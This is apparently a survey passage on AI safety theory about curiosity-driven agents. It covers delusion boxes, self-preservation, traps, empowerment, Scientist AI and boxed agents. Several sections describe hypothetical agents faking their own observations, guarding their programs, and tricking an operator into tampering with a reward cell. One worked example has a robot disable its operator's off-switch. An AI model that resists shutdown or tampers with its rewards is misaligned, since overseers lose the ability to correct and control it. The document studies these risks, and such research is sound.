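Viteri and colleagues also prove that a policy with strictly better evidence gives a higher undiscounted total of information gain, provided there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the prior gives every world a positive probability. One policy's evidence is strictly better than another's if the agent could use it to imitate, in every possible world, the records that the other policy would have collected, but not vice versa. The theorem also covers the Brier reward and other rewards that measure the change in a suitable score of the agent's beliefs.

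With finitely many possible worlds, there is a smallest prior probability, which limits how large the error in any one world can be for a given average error. If each of 16 worlds has a probability of 1/16 and the average error is 0.1%, the error in any one world is at most 1.6%. In the alarm example there is no smallest probability, so a small average error can include large errors in less and less likely worlds. If the alarm could only ring within the first 20 checks, inspecting and playing would still have the same total value, but the playing agent would know the answer for certain after 20 silent checks.

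The theorem sets no deadline by which the agent must learn anything. Some environments also make it impossible to learn everything. In another of the paper's examples, the first action reveals one of two hidden bits and makes the other permanently inaccessible, so no policy can learn both.

These results show what the rewards favour when they are maximised exactly. Viteri and colleagues trained no agents. They gave each reward the correct list of possible worlds and, where it needed beliefs, exact Bayesian updates. A system such as VIME has only an approximate belief about its model, and its learning algorithm may not find the best policy.

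### Do the lasting rewards track learning?

A die that turns out to be fair makes the rewards easy to compare. The figures below are for an agent that does not know the odds at first:

| Reward | From the 10,000th throw | Total for 10,000 throws |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 1.79 nats | about 17,900 nats |
| Information about the face shown | 1.79 nats | about 17,900 nats |
| Count bonus of 1/√n for each return to the die | 0.01 | about 199 |
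| Information about the die's odds | 0.00025 nats | about 18 nats |

The rewards that stay high don't require the agent to improve its model. The count bonus declines more slowly than the reward for information about the odds, but it depends only on the number of visits, so it would be the same if the agent had known the odds all along. The reward for information falls because the agent has learned the odds.

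Compression progress is Schmidhuber's reward for describing past experience more briefly. How long this reward lasts can depend on how the designer chose to encode the data. Viteri and colleagues showed this by constructing two artificial description languages for an ideal learner with a growing record of observations. In one, every update after the first gives a reward of at least one unit, so the total is infinite whatever the agent does. In the other, only the first update gives any reward.

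A reward that tracks learning can last if there is always something new to learn, as in Schmidhuber's example of red boxes that each hold a new pattern. An agent rewarded for information gain would keep opening boxes as long as there were new ones. Once they ran out, its reward would shrink towards zero, and its behaviour would depend on whether it had any other reward to pursue.

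## Would an ideal knowledge-seeker protect itself and its senses?

An agent rewarded for information gain can lose future reward as long as it has more to learn. It learns nothing more if someone deletes its program, and nothing about the world if its camera shows only images it made itself. Research on whether such an agent would guard against these losses mostly concerns idealised agents, which have unlimited computing power and start by considering every world that a computer program could simulate.

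### AIXI without the reward

AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, maximises reward in an unknown world. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No real computer can do this calculation. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that needs no rewards from a teacher and aims only to explore its world completely. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), knowledge-seeking agents differ from the standard reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in their utility functions.

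Orseau's agent is *entropy-seeking*, meaning it prefers observations it considers improbable. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proposed an *information-seeking* agent, which maximises the information it expects to gain about which world it is in.

In a world without randomness, the two goals are the same. Suppose the robot considers 16 such worlds equally likely, and then sees something that would happen in only four of them. It had given this observation a probability of 1/4, so the surprisal is 2 bits. The probability of each remaining world rises from 1/16 to 1/4, so the information gain is also 2 bits. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents are *strongly asymptotically optimal* in deterministic computable worlds, which means that each eventually pursues its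 goal as well as any agent could from the situation it is in by then.

The two agents respond differently to randomness. Tosses of a coin known to be fair yield surprisal but no information gain, so only the entropy-seeking agent has a reason to watch them.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter also show that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps.

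A noisy tile in *AIXIjs* captured the entropy-seeking agents but not the information-seeking one. Another demonstration followed the information-seeking agent through a 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser, which paid out at random 75% of the time. The agent was deep in the maze by step 14 and reached the dispenser at step 72. At step 200, long after it had visited every reachable tile, it was still exploring, because a few visits are not enough to tell whether a tile pays out occasionally. This persistence served learning, although the agent had a suitable model of the maze from the start.

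### A box that rewrites observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an agent would do if it could control its own inputs. Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The program can pass on the world's output or replace it with anything else. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent has explored enough to suspect the box exists.

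Ring and Orseau compared four agents:

- The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of r, it starts using the box at the latest when its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, that is 67%.
- The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, and its utility halves with every step it takes. If three faked observations would look like success and the real goal takes ten steps, even a confidence above 1/128 is enough for it to choose the box.
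- The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for each correct prediction, so it programs the box to show a predictable sequence and stops seeing the world.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some future time, and it does not use the box consistently.

The knowledge-seeker's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all worlds consistent with its history h. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, and half of them contain a box that shows the agent any image it programs. If the agent programs a red square and then sees one, it can rule out the eight worlds without a box, and ρ falls from 1 to 1/2. More faked images cannot lower ρ further, because they would appear in all eight remaining worlds. To get from 1/2 to 1/16, the agent has to look at the real world, so it has a reason to test the box but not to keep using it.

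*AIXIjs* includes a similar temptation for a reward-seeking agent, a tile that makes every later observation maximally rewarding. The agent searched the maze for the dispenser until the tile came within its planning horizon of six moves, then went straight to it, after which it had no reason to do anything else.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", because the results are less rigorous than theorems. The statement about the knowledge-seeker covers only an agent that already knows the true world when it plans, though the agent's utility still depends on what its observations would rule out. They expect an agent that has to learn about the world to behave similarly, but do not prove it.

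### Can a real learner fool itself?

Orseau thinks knowledge cannot be faked. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, he said that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it "already knows what it would introduce" (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013). He also acknowledged that his 2011 agent could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, and said that one could well call this self-delusion.

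The information-seeking agent fixes the problem with noise, but Orseau's explanation also requires the agent to work out what its own program will show. An ideal agent can do this for any program, but a trained agent may be unable to if its policy network writes the program and a separate world model never receives it as input.

Suppose the policy loads the box with a program that prints scrambled digits from 0 to 9. The digits follow from the program, so an ideal agent can predict them all and learns nothing. They look random to a limited world model, and each one yields log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of surprisal. A reward for information gain would still fade as the model learned that the digits were equally likely. But if the program showed a new, simple pattern every hundred steps, the model would improve each time, and the agent would keep earning information gain. These patterns would work like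 Schmidhuber's red boxes, except that the agent would be filling the boxes itself, so its model would improve only at predicting patterns the agent had made.

Forgetting creates a similar loophole. The reward for Ring and Orseau's agent depends on its whole history, so seeing an old room again adds nothing. But a neural network can forget the room while training on something else, and the room then produces prediction errors again. If the reward depends only on the current model's errors, damage to the model can increase the reward.

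So the argument does not automatically carry over to approximate beliefs. It holds to the extent that the agent's beliefs include the effects of its own programs and its reward does not treat old information as new. A trained system could fail to meet either condition, and an experiment would be needed to show whether any system learns to exploit such a failure.

### When someone can change the agent's program

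In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau make the agent vulnerable by storing its program inside the world, which can read, change or delete it. For comparison, they introduce a *survival agent*, which gets a reward of 1 at each step if its program is still the original.

The reward-seeking agent ends up behaving just like this survival agent. Once it has the delusion box, it can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so it only has to preserve the program that operates the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case, in which the only possible change to the agent turns it into a "simpleton" that always repeats one action and sees no reward. The agent can also watch for danger, because it still observes the real world while the box fakes its reward.

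The prediction-seeker must replace its observations to make them predictable, but then it cannot see threats coming. The goal-seeker may look for a safe place to use the box, and could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to protect its program, because it can no longer choose informative actions if something replaces that program. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous" but does not turn it into a survival agent. An intact program is necessary for learning but does not produce it alone. Their argument uses a simpler agent in place of the knowledge-seeker, one that earns 1 for every observation it failed to predict, and assumes that a modified agent sees only predictable observations.

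An example shows how much the two kinds of agent can differ. Suppose the robot expects to learn 8 bits from the rest of the maze. It could learn another 2 bits behind one door, but it has a 30% chance of being destroyed as it enters and learning nothing there.

| Plan | Expected information, without discounting |
|---|---|
| Enter the dangerous room first | 0.7 × (2 + 8) = 7 bits |
| Never enter it | 8 bits |
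| Explore everything else, then enter it | 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 9.4 bits |

The survival agent never enters the dangerous room. The knowledge-seeker protects itself in order to learn, so it is careful while it still has a lot to learn and takes the risk once survival no longer helps it learn. Discounting makes it take the risk sooner, because the safe rooms it would lose by dying lie in the future and count for less.

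This example assumes that the robot knows about the danger. Orseau told MIRI that, even in the usual framework where an agent's program is outside the world, an agent can foresee that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors and limbs and cut it off from further information. Tampering with memory is harder to guard against. In another paper, he and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's record of its past, and he says it appears difficult for an agent to notice such changes in general. A knowledge-seeker could therefore have reason to protect its records but fail to notice that they had been altered.

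### Trying everything, including death

An agent can have a good reason to survive and still be destroyed. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that destruction is almost unavoidable for reward-seeking agents that have a kind of guaranteed success called strong asymptotic optimality in every computable world, including random ones.

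This guarantee only requires the agent to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up, so even an agent that has fallen into a trap where every action gives zero reward satisfies it. The guarantee still forces the agent to keep experimenting.

Suppose the agent has pressed a red button seven times without benefit and never presses it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after the eighth press. Because the agent never presses the button again, it fails to become optimal in that world, which breaks the guarantee. It therefore has to press the button an eighth time, and the same argument applies to the ninth. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma, and it covers action sequences of any length.

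They assume that the true world has no "heaven", a way to receive nearly the maximum reward forever. An agent already in heaven would gain nothing from the button. For a reward-seeking agent, a permanently working delusion box would be a heaven. However, the three best-known agents with guarantees of this kind try everything even if a heaven exists.

Suppose a sequence of actions has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, and the opportunity to take it keeps coming back. The agent's chance of surviving 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%. With infinitely many attempts, destruction is certain. By the theorem, any event, including the agent's destruction, therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

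Cohen and colleagues interpret the second outcome as incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of freedom before it could no longer destroy itself. This interpretation is not part of the proof, and they acknowledge that an event could become inaccessible for unusual reasons other than incapacitation. An agent that made itself indestructible would satisfy the theorem without being incapacitated. A similar theorem for agents that become optimal only on average over time has a slightly weaker conclusion, because opportunities for destruction may continue at a vanishing rate.

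AIXI is an exception because it has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action always giving 0. With γ = 0.9, one early try of the second action is worth 0.5875 on a scale where always taking the first is worth 0.5. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that the second action will always give 0 has risen to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying the second action, even though it may start giving 1 at step 101.

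Neither theorem directly covers an agent rewarded only for knowledge. But the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, which the main theorem covers, follows a knowledge-seeker's policy whenever it explores. So does BayesExp, which becomes optimal only on average and so falls under the weaker theorem. A pure knowledge-seeker also lacks AIXI's reason to stop exploring, because it has no safe reward to give up, and only the learning it might lose elsewhere can deter it from exploring.

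### Known dangers and unknown traps

Ring and Orseau's agent protects itself by planning, so it can only avoid dangers that its beliefs include. If the maze robot thinks a door has a 30% chance of destroying it, it can leave that door until last so that it keeps learning. But suppose it thinks each unfamiliar floor tile has a 0.1% chance of being a trap, when the true figure is 5%. The same desire to keep learning then sends it across 100 such tiles, because it believes it has a 90% chance of surviving when its real chance is 0.6%.

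The 2013 result shows that an information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, but the agent can give a trap a low value only once it has evidence that the trap is there. This problem therefore remains if nothing distinguishes a trap from a safe tile beforehand.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Without this assumption, some popular methods are especially vulnerable. An agent that uses *posterior sampling* picks one world at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. According to the LessWrong post *computational complexity of rl with traps*, such an agent is "more or less guaranteed to walk into any trap" if it has enough time, because it will eventually pick a world in which the trap looks like a good place to go.

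Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee maximises expected reward most of the time, but is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor act. They prove that Mentee eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of a handover falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must be trusted not to do anything disastrous.

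Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 grid world. Each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 75%. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor or any of three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of its steps.

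The other agents failed even though they initially assigned each unseen cell a 25% chance of being a trap, which was higher than the real figure. Their methods of exploring still gave them reasons to enter those cells. They also planned only six moves ahead, so an agent exploring for information expected a trap to take away at most six moves of learning.

Mentee's protection covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues point out that poor generalisation could still lead it to its destruction while it is pursuing reward. The remedy also suits a pure knowledge-seeker poorly. Mentee can leave exploration to its mentor because it also has reward to pursue. A knowledge-seeker only explores, so it would leave everything to the mentor, unless it could learn from the mentor which places are safe and then explore those by itself.

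### Lava and slippery ice

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared curiosity with empowerment, an agent's influence over what happens next. The agent moved through a grid world containing walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice that made it slip in random directions. It started in a corner, and the way out was a narrow gap between walls and lava. After the gap, it could reach a larger area by a short route across ice or a longer, more reliable one.

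The simpler of their two agents kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. Over 10,000 steps and five runs per reward, it behaved as follows:

- With a reward for information gain, it discovered the most states but died often, because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip, and slipped into the lava.
- With a reward for empowerment, it stayed in its starting state and never died.
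- With the sum of the two rewards, it explored most of the world and found more new states per death than with information gain alone.

The empowerment measure covered only one step ahead. An agent whose three actions reliably lead to three different results has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of influence. This is the maximum in any cell, so an agent that has learned to control its starting cell can't increase its empowerment by leaving. A measure that covered more steps might have given it a reason to go where it had more options.

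The deaths don't contradict Ring and Orseau, because lava only ended an episode and another one followed, much as a curious agent in a video game loses only its place when it dies. An agent that expects to come back has much less reason to protect itself than one whose program someone can permanently delete. A proper test of self-protection would need to make death end all learning and give the agent a way to predict its death.

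The second agent, a version of Dreamer, learned its own world model from images. When rewarded for information gain, it fixated on walls that moved at random and made little progress. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that, in practice, information gain often fails to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. But for this agent, they measured how far each new image changed its belief about the *current state*. Even an agent that knows exactly how the walls move never runs out of this kind of information, just as each roll of a fair die tells you something new. The result shows that this measure fails in a random world, but it is not good evidence about a reward for learning fixed rules.

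In these image-based tests, empowerment worked better in random environments, while novelty and information gain worked better in predictable ones. When walls or other obstacles moved at random, the empowerment agent could not keep its influence by standing still, so it kept moving.

### Does curiosity bring power-seeking with it?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that curiosity leads an ideal agent to seek power, meaning broad control over states and options, even without an immediate reward for doing so. In earlier arguments, agents seek power because it helps them get reward later. If Hayashi and Takahashi are right, an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity would also tend to expand its control.

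Their argument starts from Self-AIXI, an agent that approximates AIXI by learning to predict its own actions. They add a term to its objective that measures how far these predictions, ζ, are from the optimal policy, π*. They then derive an equation that, for a single step and leaving out the averages, amounts to

variational empowerment = I − KL(π* ‖ ζ)

Here, I is the mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows, or empowerment. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the KL term falls to zero, so Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises its empowerment.

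This does not follow, because closing the gap between ζ and π* does not increase I. Suppose a robot is in a hall where its actions give it 2 bits of influence, and the KL term is 0.5. Learning closes the gap and raises its variational empowerment from 1.5 to 2. If the same robot is in a locked closet where every action has the same result, closing the gap raises its variational empowerment from −0.5 to 0. The robot has maximised variational empowerment in the paper's sense in both places, but nothing in the equation gives it a reason to leave the closet.

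The paper's definition of I also has a problem. It uses the agent's later history to represent the results of its actions, but that history includes the actions themselves. Taken literally, the definition would give an agent with four actions 2 bits of "influence" per step even in the closet, because the history always shows which actions the agent took. To measure control over the world, the definition has to leave the actions out.

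Even if the equations worked, they would describe an agent that maximises an external reward, and none of Hayashi and Takahashi's results concerns an agent whose only reward is knowledge. The convergence result shows that Self-AIXI eventually earns as much reward as AIXI, provided that it gives the true world a nonzero probability and has a rich enough set of possible policies. Hayashi and Takahashi also assume unlimited computation and an agent that can approximate its own empowerment, and they report no experiments.

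The step from curiosity to power rests on a verbal argument. In its example, two regions offer the same short-term reward, but one has many possible actions and partial knowledge, while the other has fewer actions and less information. An empowerment-seeking agent prefers the first region because it may lead to valuable strategies later. But this agent is assumed to seek empowerment, and the regions differ in both control and knowledge, so the example cannot show that curiosity alone would lead to the same choice.

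Curiosity and empowerment are different quantities. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines the value of an action for a knowledge-seeker as the mutual information between future observations and the unknown facts about the world. Empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's *actions* and future observations. The two can come apart completely:

| Situation | Expected information gain | Empowerment |
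|---|---|---|
| A switch with 16 settings that the agent already understands | 0 | 4 bits |
| A die of unknown bias that rolls by itself | More than 0 | 0 |

In the ice world, one reward led the agent to explore, while the other kept it at home. In the alarm example, too, empowerment favoured the display over finding out about the alarm.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) reports a connection between empowerment and *plasticity*, which is how much an agent's observations can influence the agent. But an agent can be influenced by its observations without seeking to control them.

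Curiosity can still sometimes give an agent a reason to gain control. If a lever opens the door to an unexplored room, an agent that plans for information gain has a reason to learn how to use the lever and to keep it working. It loses that reason once it has learned everything about the room. An agent rewarded for empowerment would still value the lever because it lets the agent choose whether to open the door.

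## Does rewarding only knowledge already create a goal-directed agent?

An agent that looks after a lever because the lever opens an unexplored room seems to be pursuing a goal, but it has no preference about what the room contains. Two people could therefore agree on everything the agent would do and still disagree about whether it is goal-directed, meaning that it prefers some futures to others and chooses actions to bring about the ones it prefers.

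### The same machinery with another reward

A reward maximiser's policy, value function and planner work the same way whatever the source of the reward, which is why Plan2Explore could replace its disagreement reward with a task reward. If a system is goal-directed because it gives up points now to get more later, then one that does the same with bits of information should be too, because the calculation is the same.

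Such an agent also prefers futures in which it keeps observing new things. People may want to switch it off, or use the resources it needs for something else. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are useful for almost any final goal, and discusses the worry that this includes the goal of accurate prediction.

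*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes how rewarding only knowledge could create a goal-directed agent. A system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might benefit from making the world more predictable. One rewarded for information gain would instead favour a world with plenty left to learn. Either system would have a reason to change its surroundings, although its reward depends only on its own predictions or beliefs.

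### Neutral about the answer

The first argument against this is that an information-seeking agent has no preference about which answer it finds. In the earlier example of a charger hidden in one of eight rooms, the agent gains 3 bits by learning where the charger is, whichever room that turns out to be. An agent that needed to recharge would much prefer to find it in a nearby room.

Bengio and Richardson's 2026 paper contains a relevant formal test, although it concerns the training of predictors. The test is to swap futures that the prior treats as equally likely and check whether the training objective still gives the same score. An objective that rewards a predictor for bringing about one of these futures fails. Information gain passes only in part. Swapping two equally likely answers leaves the reward unchanged, so the agent has no stake in which answer is true. But swapping a future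 in which the agent opens the room with one in which it walks past changes the reward, so the agent does have a stake in finding out.

This neutrality rules out some goals. For instance, the agent has no reason of its own to make a particular person rich, though it might do so if that person would pay for a better telescope. The supply of information may also run out, since an agent with a finite number of possibilities to distinguish can expect to gain only a finite amount in total.

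Choosing an informative experiment doesn't require a lasting policy, either. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a language model called Ibis0 outputs its beliefs as probabilities, and a formula then picks the available experiment with the highest expected information gain.

Across several biological datasets, this approach extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best policy using a frontier model, although the top policies were tied on one dataset. When the researchers asked Ibis0 to choose an experiment directly, without extended reasoning, it did no better than other naive methods. The good choices therefore depended on a formula outside the model. The formula scores only the next experiment, so it does not count the value of being able to run better ones later.

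### A two-step wait for three bits

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. A robot has three steps. It can read at each step and gain 0.2 bits each time, or it can spend two steps building an instrument, which teaches it nothing, and use it on the third to gain 3 bits. With a discount factor γ, the two plans are worth:

- reading: 0.2 × (1 + γ + γ²)
- building: 3γ²

| Discount factor | Reading | Building |
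|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.28 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.35 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.54 bits | 2.43 bits |

A robot that considers only the next step chooses to read, because reading earns an immediate reward of 0.2 and building earns 0. A robot that plans three steps ahead chooses to build if its discount factor is above about 0.31. Discount factors in reinforcement learning are typically much higher, such as the 0.99 used for novelty rewards in Montezuma's Revenge.

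Both robots have the same reward, so the reward alone can't determine whether curiosity creates an agent. The argument that it does applies to the planner, and the argument that it doesn't applies to the one-step robot.

A limited supply of information limits how long the planner will work on a project, but a large supply can still justify a very long one. Suppose the robot does not discount and could otherwise keep reading indefinitely. Each step it works on the instrument means giving up 0.2 bits it would have gained by reading, so it would work for at most 13 steps to build an instrument that yields 3 bits once. For 300 bits, it would work for almost 1,500.

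The one-step robot's caution depends partly on how someone wrote its list of options. If "build the instrument and take a measurement" is a single option, the robot compares 3 bits with 0.2 bits and immediately chooses to build. Whoever carries out the order then does the two building steps, so a system that never plans ahead can still start a large project.

### Horizon, actions and what carries over

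With a horizon of two steps, the robot never builds, because the measurement comes on the third step. A long horizon makes no difference if the robot has no building materials.

Giving the robot more actions can lead it to protect itself. Suppose it has four steps, and an operator has a 40% chance of switching it off after the second. The robot can use one step to disable the switch. If it starts building immediately instead, the plan is worth 0.6 × (3γ² + 0.2γ³), including a last step of reading. If it disables the switch first, the plan is worth 3γ³.

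With γ = 0.5, leaving the switch alone yields about 0.47 bits and disabling it first yields about 0.38, so the robot builds and leaves the switch alone. With γ = 0.9, the values are 1.55 and 2.19 bits, so it disables the switch first. The robot's choice changes at γ = 0.625. An agent can therefore be patient enough to build an instrument but not to resist shutdown.

This also depends on whether the robot's beliefs, its half-built instrument and the rewards it counts each carry over between episodes. If the robot keeps its beliefs, it earns the 3 bits only once. If its beliefs are erased after every episode, it will keep building and measuring to earn the same 3 bits again, without any lasting increase in knowledge.

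But keeping its beliefs does not make the robot plan beyond the current episode. In two-step episodes, it still has no reason to start building if it ignores rewards from later episodes. If it counts those rewards and the half-built instrument survives, it has a reason to begin in one episode and finish in the next. The four marks of agent behaviour then appear as follows, assuming each robot maximises its return exactly:

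| Design | Accepts a loss now | Resumes after interruption | Makes lasting changes | Protects its ability to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step chooser with building as separate steps | No | No | No | No |
| Three-step planner, γ above 0.31 | Yes | No time to | Yes | No |
| Long-horizon planner that can only read | No | Weak evidence, since reading pays at once | No | No |
| Long-horizon planner that can build and disable its switch, high γ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
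| Two-step episodes, later rewards ignored | No | No | No | No |
| Two-step episodes, later rewards counted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it can reach the switch |

A trained robot might show fewer of these marks. If it has never seen a finished instrument and its world model does not predict what one would reveal, it cannot discover that building one is worthwhile.

### Choosing experiments without carrying them out

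Scientist AI, a proposal by Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero, would limit several of these factors at once. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and propose to limit the first two while increasing the third.

The 2025 paper describes a system with two main parts. A world model proposes theories and gives each a probability, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. To choose experiments, a third network trains on imagined results:

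1. The system samples a possible experiment.
2. It samples a theory from its current beliefs.
3. It samples an outcome that the theory predicts for this experiment.
4. It compares the probability of the outcome under this theory with its probability averaged over all theories.

If the theory gives the outcome an 80% chance and the average is 20%, the ratio is 4, and its logarithm is 2 bits. Averaging this over many samples gives the expected information gain. An experiment generator then learns to propose informative experiments more often. Humans perform or simulate the chosen experiment and add the results to the data. Scientist AI also serves as a *guardrail* that screens out dangerous or unethical proposals.

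The generator in the instrument example is a one-step chooser. If its probabilities were proportional to information gain and the whole building project were one option, it would propose the instrument about 94% of the time. The humans would do the building, so the laboratory as a whole could show signs of agent behaviour that the generator lacks. If someone trained the generator to maximise the total gain from a long series of experiments, the training would also favour proposing preparatory steps that are uninformative in themselves.

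*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes that the system keep no memory between queries, so the same question always gets the same answer, and that it be trained on a fixed dataset. The paper still warns that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with "the sources of information gain". It proposes excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and treating the system's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in the query. This is difficult for whoever writes the query, because they have to recognise tampering in advance.

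### The later safety argument

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues focus on the *Predictor*, the component that makes predictions. Training penalises it for deviating from the best probabilities given a fixed dataset. It gains no reward by manipulating future data, because data collected after deployment can be used only in a later training run. The developers also must not choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after deployment. In terms of the instrument example, the Predictor has no later step whose reward it could increase by acting now.

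Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, and the paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. It calls a Predictor dangerous if its answers, after screening by the guardrail, raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The theorem sorts possible Predictors by training loss and shows that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of Predictors that are, before training, dangerous at any one level of loss, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

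Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors could be strongly correlated, since one false belief about what harms people might affect thousands of judgments. The theorem identifies what a safety case would have to establish, but it cannot show that a real system is safe by itself, because nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice.

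Predictions can also influence events when people read them. If several forecasts would each come true once published, accuracy alone does not determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to *scaffolding*, ordinary code around the Predictor. This code must follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

In another example, forecasts push a marker left or right along a line. A Predictor that passes the swap test cannot steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 has a mirror-image pull towards −5. It could still hold the marker at 0, which is its own mirror image. The test therefore prevents steering towards some targets but not all.

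### Does the agent come back in the scaffold?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, objects that a system that is asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. It also argues that seeking out information as an agent tends to be the best way to do science.

The 2025 paper partly answers the first objection, since the guardrail could reject a dangerous plan. But it acknowledges that asking for plans can bring back the risks of goal-seeking, because picking highly probable plans might resemble maximising a reward. The guardrail would then have to reject the harmful plans.

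The second objection is that having Scientist AI choose experiments while humans organise the work may be slower than using an agent that plans and runs a whole series itself. In the instrument example, a one-step chooser that has to select each step separately learns 0.6 bits over three steps, while the planner learns 3 bits. Humans can remove this disadvantage by offering the whole project as one option, but only if they have already thought of it.

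Anyone who wants more speed can connect the Predictor to a planner. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor forecasts their consequences. Bengio and colleagues explicitly state that their proof does not cover the safety of such agentic scaffolds. The design could still help if people find a written goal easier to inspect than one hidden in a network's weights, but the complete system would be an agent.

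### A reward maximiser in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) instead describes an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that maximises a reward given by a human operator, but only within the current episode. The operator and the computer exchange text in a sealed room. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

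The agent could affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until all the rewards for the episode are final, so outside power is useless to it. Inside the room, it may still have a limited form of self-protection, because it may have a reason to keep the operator from pressing the button. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may seek power within the box, and set a time limit on each episode.

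BoMAI uses information gain, about both the world and how a human mentor acts, only to determine how likely the mentor is to take over an episode. Information gain is not part of the agent's reward, so exploration happens without the agent ever planning to gain information for its own sake.

A knowledge-seeker in the same room would have similar limits if it counted only the information gained during the current episode. Even if it kept its beliefs from one episode to the next, it would have no reason to start an outside project that would produce results only after the episode ended. But it would have a reason to keep asking the operator questions for as long as possible.

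The room alone is not enough, because the agent also has to believe that outside events cannot affect its reward. It might suspect that its true reward is the number stored in a memory cell. It could then see value in tricking the operator into having someone alter that cell after the episode. Normal experience would not disprove this hypothesis if nobody had ever tampered with the memory.

Cohen and colleagues therefore give less initial weight to world models that need more memory to simulate an episode. Each additional memory cell multiplies the weight by a number β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. They prove that the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

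The proof assumes that any accurate model in which outside tampering affects the reward needs more memory than a correct model does. The evidence for this is weak. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This fits the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it does not test the two kinds of model in the assumption.

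Cohen and colleagues also address the objection that the agent might give convincing but wrong answers, since its reward depends on the operator's judgment. They consider this manageable because people can discover the errors and improve the procedure. They suggest asking the agent, in the next episode, for the best arguments against its proposal.

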